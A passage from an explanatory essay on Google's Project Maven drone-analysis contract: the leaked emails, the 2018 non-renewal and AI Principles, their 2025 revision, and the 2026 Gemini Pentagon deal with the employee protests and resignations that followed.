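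Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, took a position between the two camps. He told Hsu that reconnaissance and missile defense could be ethical uses of AI, and that a treaty banning autonomous weapons would let Google's researchers work on defense without fearing that their AI would kill people. But such a treaty would still allow drone strikes ordered by humans, which also worried the petition's signers.

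### What the leak added

According to the Times, an employee opposed to Pentagon contracts supplied the emails. The leak was therefore itself an act of protest, and an opponent of the contract chose which messages the public first saw.

The emails gave the protesters evidence that Google's leaders had foreseen the objection. That spring, Google had been describing the ethics of military AI as an open question it was still working through. The emails showed that Li and her colleagues had discussed it as a publicity problem the previous September. This must have looked like confirmation to employees who already thought executives were hiding things from them. VentureBeat (2018) called the words of leaders like Li the "most revealing" part of the affair.

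The sums in the emails were also larger than the $9 million Greene had mentioned to staff, so employees who had accepted Maven as a small experiment now had grounds to see it as a way into military contracting.

The emails leaked too late to explain the size of the protest. The petition had nearly 4,000 signatures in mid-May and slightly more than 4,000 at the start of June, which means few people could have signed because of the emails.

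### The decision not to renew

Greene announced the decision on Friday 1 June, at her weekly briefing for cloud staff. "And there will be no follow-on to Maven," she said, according to Bloomberg's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018) reproduces Gizmodo's fuller account of the meeting. In that account, Greene said that Google would not choose to pursue Maven today because the backlash had been terrible for the company, and that it had taken on the work when it was pursuing military contracts more aggressively. Neither account reports her mentioning the emails or says when Google made the decision.

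The timing gives some reason to think the leak mattered. The contract had nine months left, so Google did not have to decide by June, and Brin had been defending the work only about a week earlier. Li and the company both gave the Times statements for its article, so executives knew before 30 May that it was coming and had more than two days to react.

But Google had another reason to settle the matter that Friday. It was about to publish the AI Principles, which staff had been waiting for since March. If it had announced a ban on AI weapons while leaving Maven's future open, the argument would have started again at once. The 1 June meeting was the last of Greene's weekly meetings before the principles came out. Google had already told the Times that the new rules would preclude the use of AI in weaponry, so it had decided on the ban before anyone outside the company read the emails, unless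 the reporters' questions prompted it.

The protest was also becoming a commercial problem for Google, which wanted a share of JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract far larger than Maven. Bloomberg's *Google petition threatens Pentagon cloud contracts* (2018) cites a senior defense official who in April called the ambivalence within Google "baggage" that made it a less attractive partner.

The petition and the resignations therefore probably did most to end Google's work on Maven, though the emails may have brought the announcement forward by days or weeks. The backlash that Greene blamed had lasted three months, and the emails had been public for two days when she spoke.

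Google also gave up less than the petition asked for. It did not cancel the contract, and its engineers kept working on Maven until March 2019. The organizers still told the signers that afternoon that "Today was big," adding that Greene had said Google "will not pursue similar DoD contracts." The Intercept reported that Google had made no commitment to forgo other military contracts involving AI. Both could be true, since Google could decide which contracts counted as similar.

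When the contract ended, another technology company took over the work. Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, emailed staff that this company would run some of it on Google's basic cloud computing service, without Google's AI products. The Intercept, which obtained the email, thought Walker was hedging on the promise to leave. Google's remaining role was close to the "vanilla cloud technology" that Li had wanted to announce in 2017.

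### What the AI Principles allowed

The AI Principles set seven objectives, such as avoiding unfair bias and being accountable to people, and listed four kinds of AI that Google would not design or deploy:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm
- weapons, and anything else built mainly to injure people or to "directly facilitate" injuring them
- surveillance tools that break "internationally accepted norms"
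- anything meant for a purpose that goes against established principles of human rights or international law

Google said it would continue to work with governments and the military in other areas, including cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

These rules might not have excluded Maven. Google could say that software which only marks objects for an analyst to check does not "directly" facilitate injury. Critics could answer that finding targets was one of the main reasons the military wanted the video analyzed.

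The surveillance rule was no clearer. Peter Asaro, a professor at The New School who helped write the academics' letter, objected that countries dispute the norms on espionage, mass surveillance and even drone surveillance. Stanford CIS's *Google Backtracks, Says Its AI Will Not Be Used for Weapons* quotes his view that, on some readings of the rule, Google should have rejected Maven. His criticism is convincing because a company bound only by accepted norms can do a great deal where countries haven't agreed on any. Asaro had also pointed out to Bloomberg that many of Google's cloud services depended on its AI, which made it hard to sell the military cloud services without AI.

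The rules did give employees a public text to hold Google to. It lasted for less than seven years.

### The pledge removed

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the prohibitions on weapons and surveillance from its principles. The current version still calls for human oversight and respect for international law and human rights. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, co-wrote the post announcing the revision and later said that "nothing's changed about our principles." Alex Turner, then a research scientist at DeepMind, recalls in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that he pointed out the contradiction in an internal channel.

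In late April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini, its main family of AI models, on classified networks. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reports that Google signed hours after more than 600 employees had publicly asked Pichai to refuse. Maven had covered one task, analyzing drone video, but the new agreement allows "any lawful government purpose." *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) says this includes mission planning and weapons targeting.

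The contract says the technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Legal experts told Beatrice Nolan that this wording doesn't bind the Pentagon (*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, 2026).

Google did not retreat this time. It told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military and would continue to. By early May the letter had about a thousand signatures, a quarter of the 2018 total. Google's competitors had also signed agreements with the Pentagon. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that on 1 May the Pentagon named eight companies with such agreements.

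Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, thought that layoffs had weakened workers' influence. She also said that after Maven Google had "started to crack down on internal communication," closing many mailing lists and its internal social network. Because she had quit, she probably knows much of this from former colleagues. If she is right, Google closed the kind of channel through which most employees had learned of Maven.

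A DeepMind researcher who asked for anonymity complained that Google had never clearly told staff it was negotiating the deal, or that it had signed. Turner's experience supports this, as he found out late at night from a group chat on the private messaging app Signal.

More people have left since. René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on Android security, resigned in June, and *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) takes its title from his complaint. Turner left the same month. Two more DeepMind researchers, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, resigned in October. Liguori said she could not stay at a company that was going to help kill people (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). Google told the BBC that it reviews all its public-sector contracts through a consistent process that includes its AI Principles, according to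 *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of the BBC's report.

Liguori spoke out despite a lifetime agreement not to disparage Google. In early November, a Google executive told staff in Britain that the company would not enforce that clause against former employees who criticize it.
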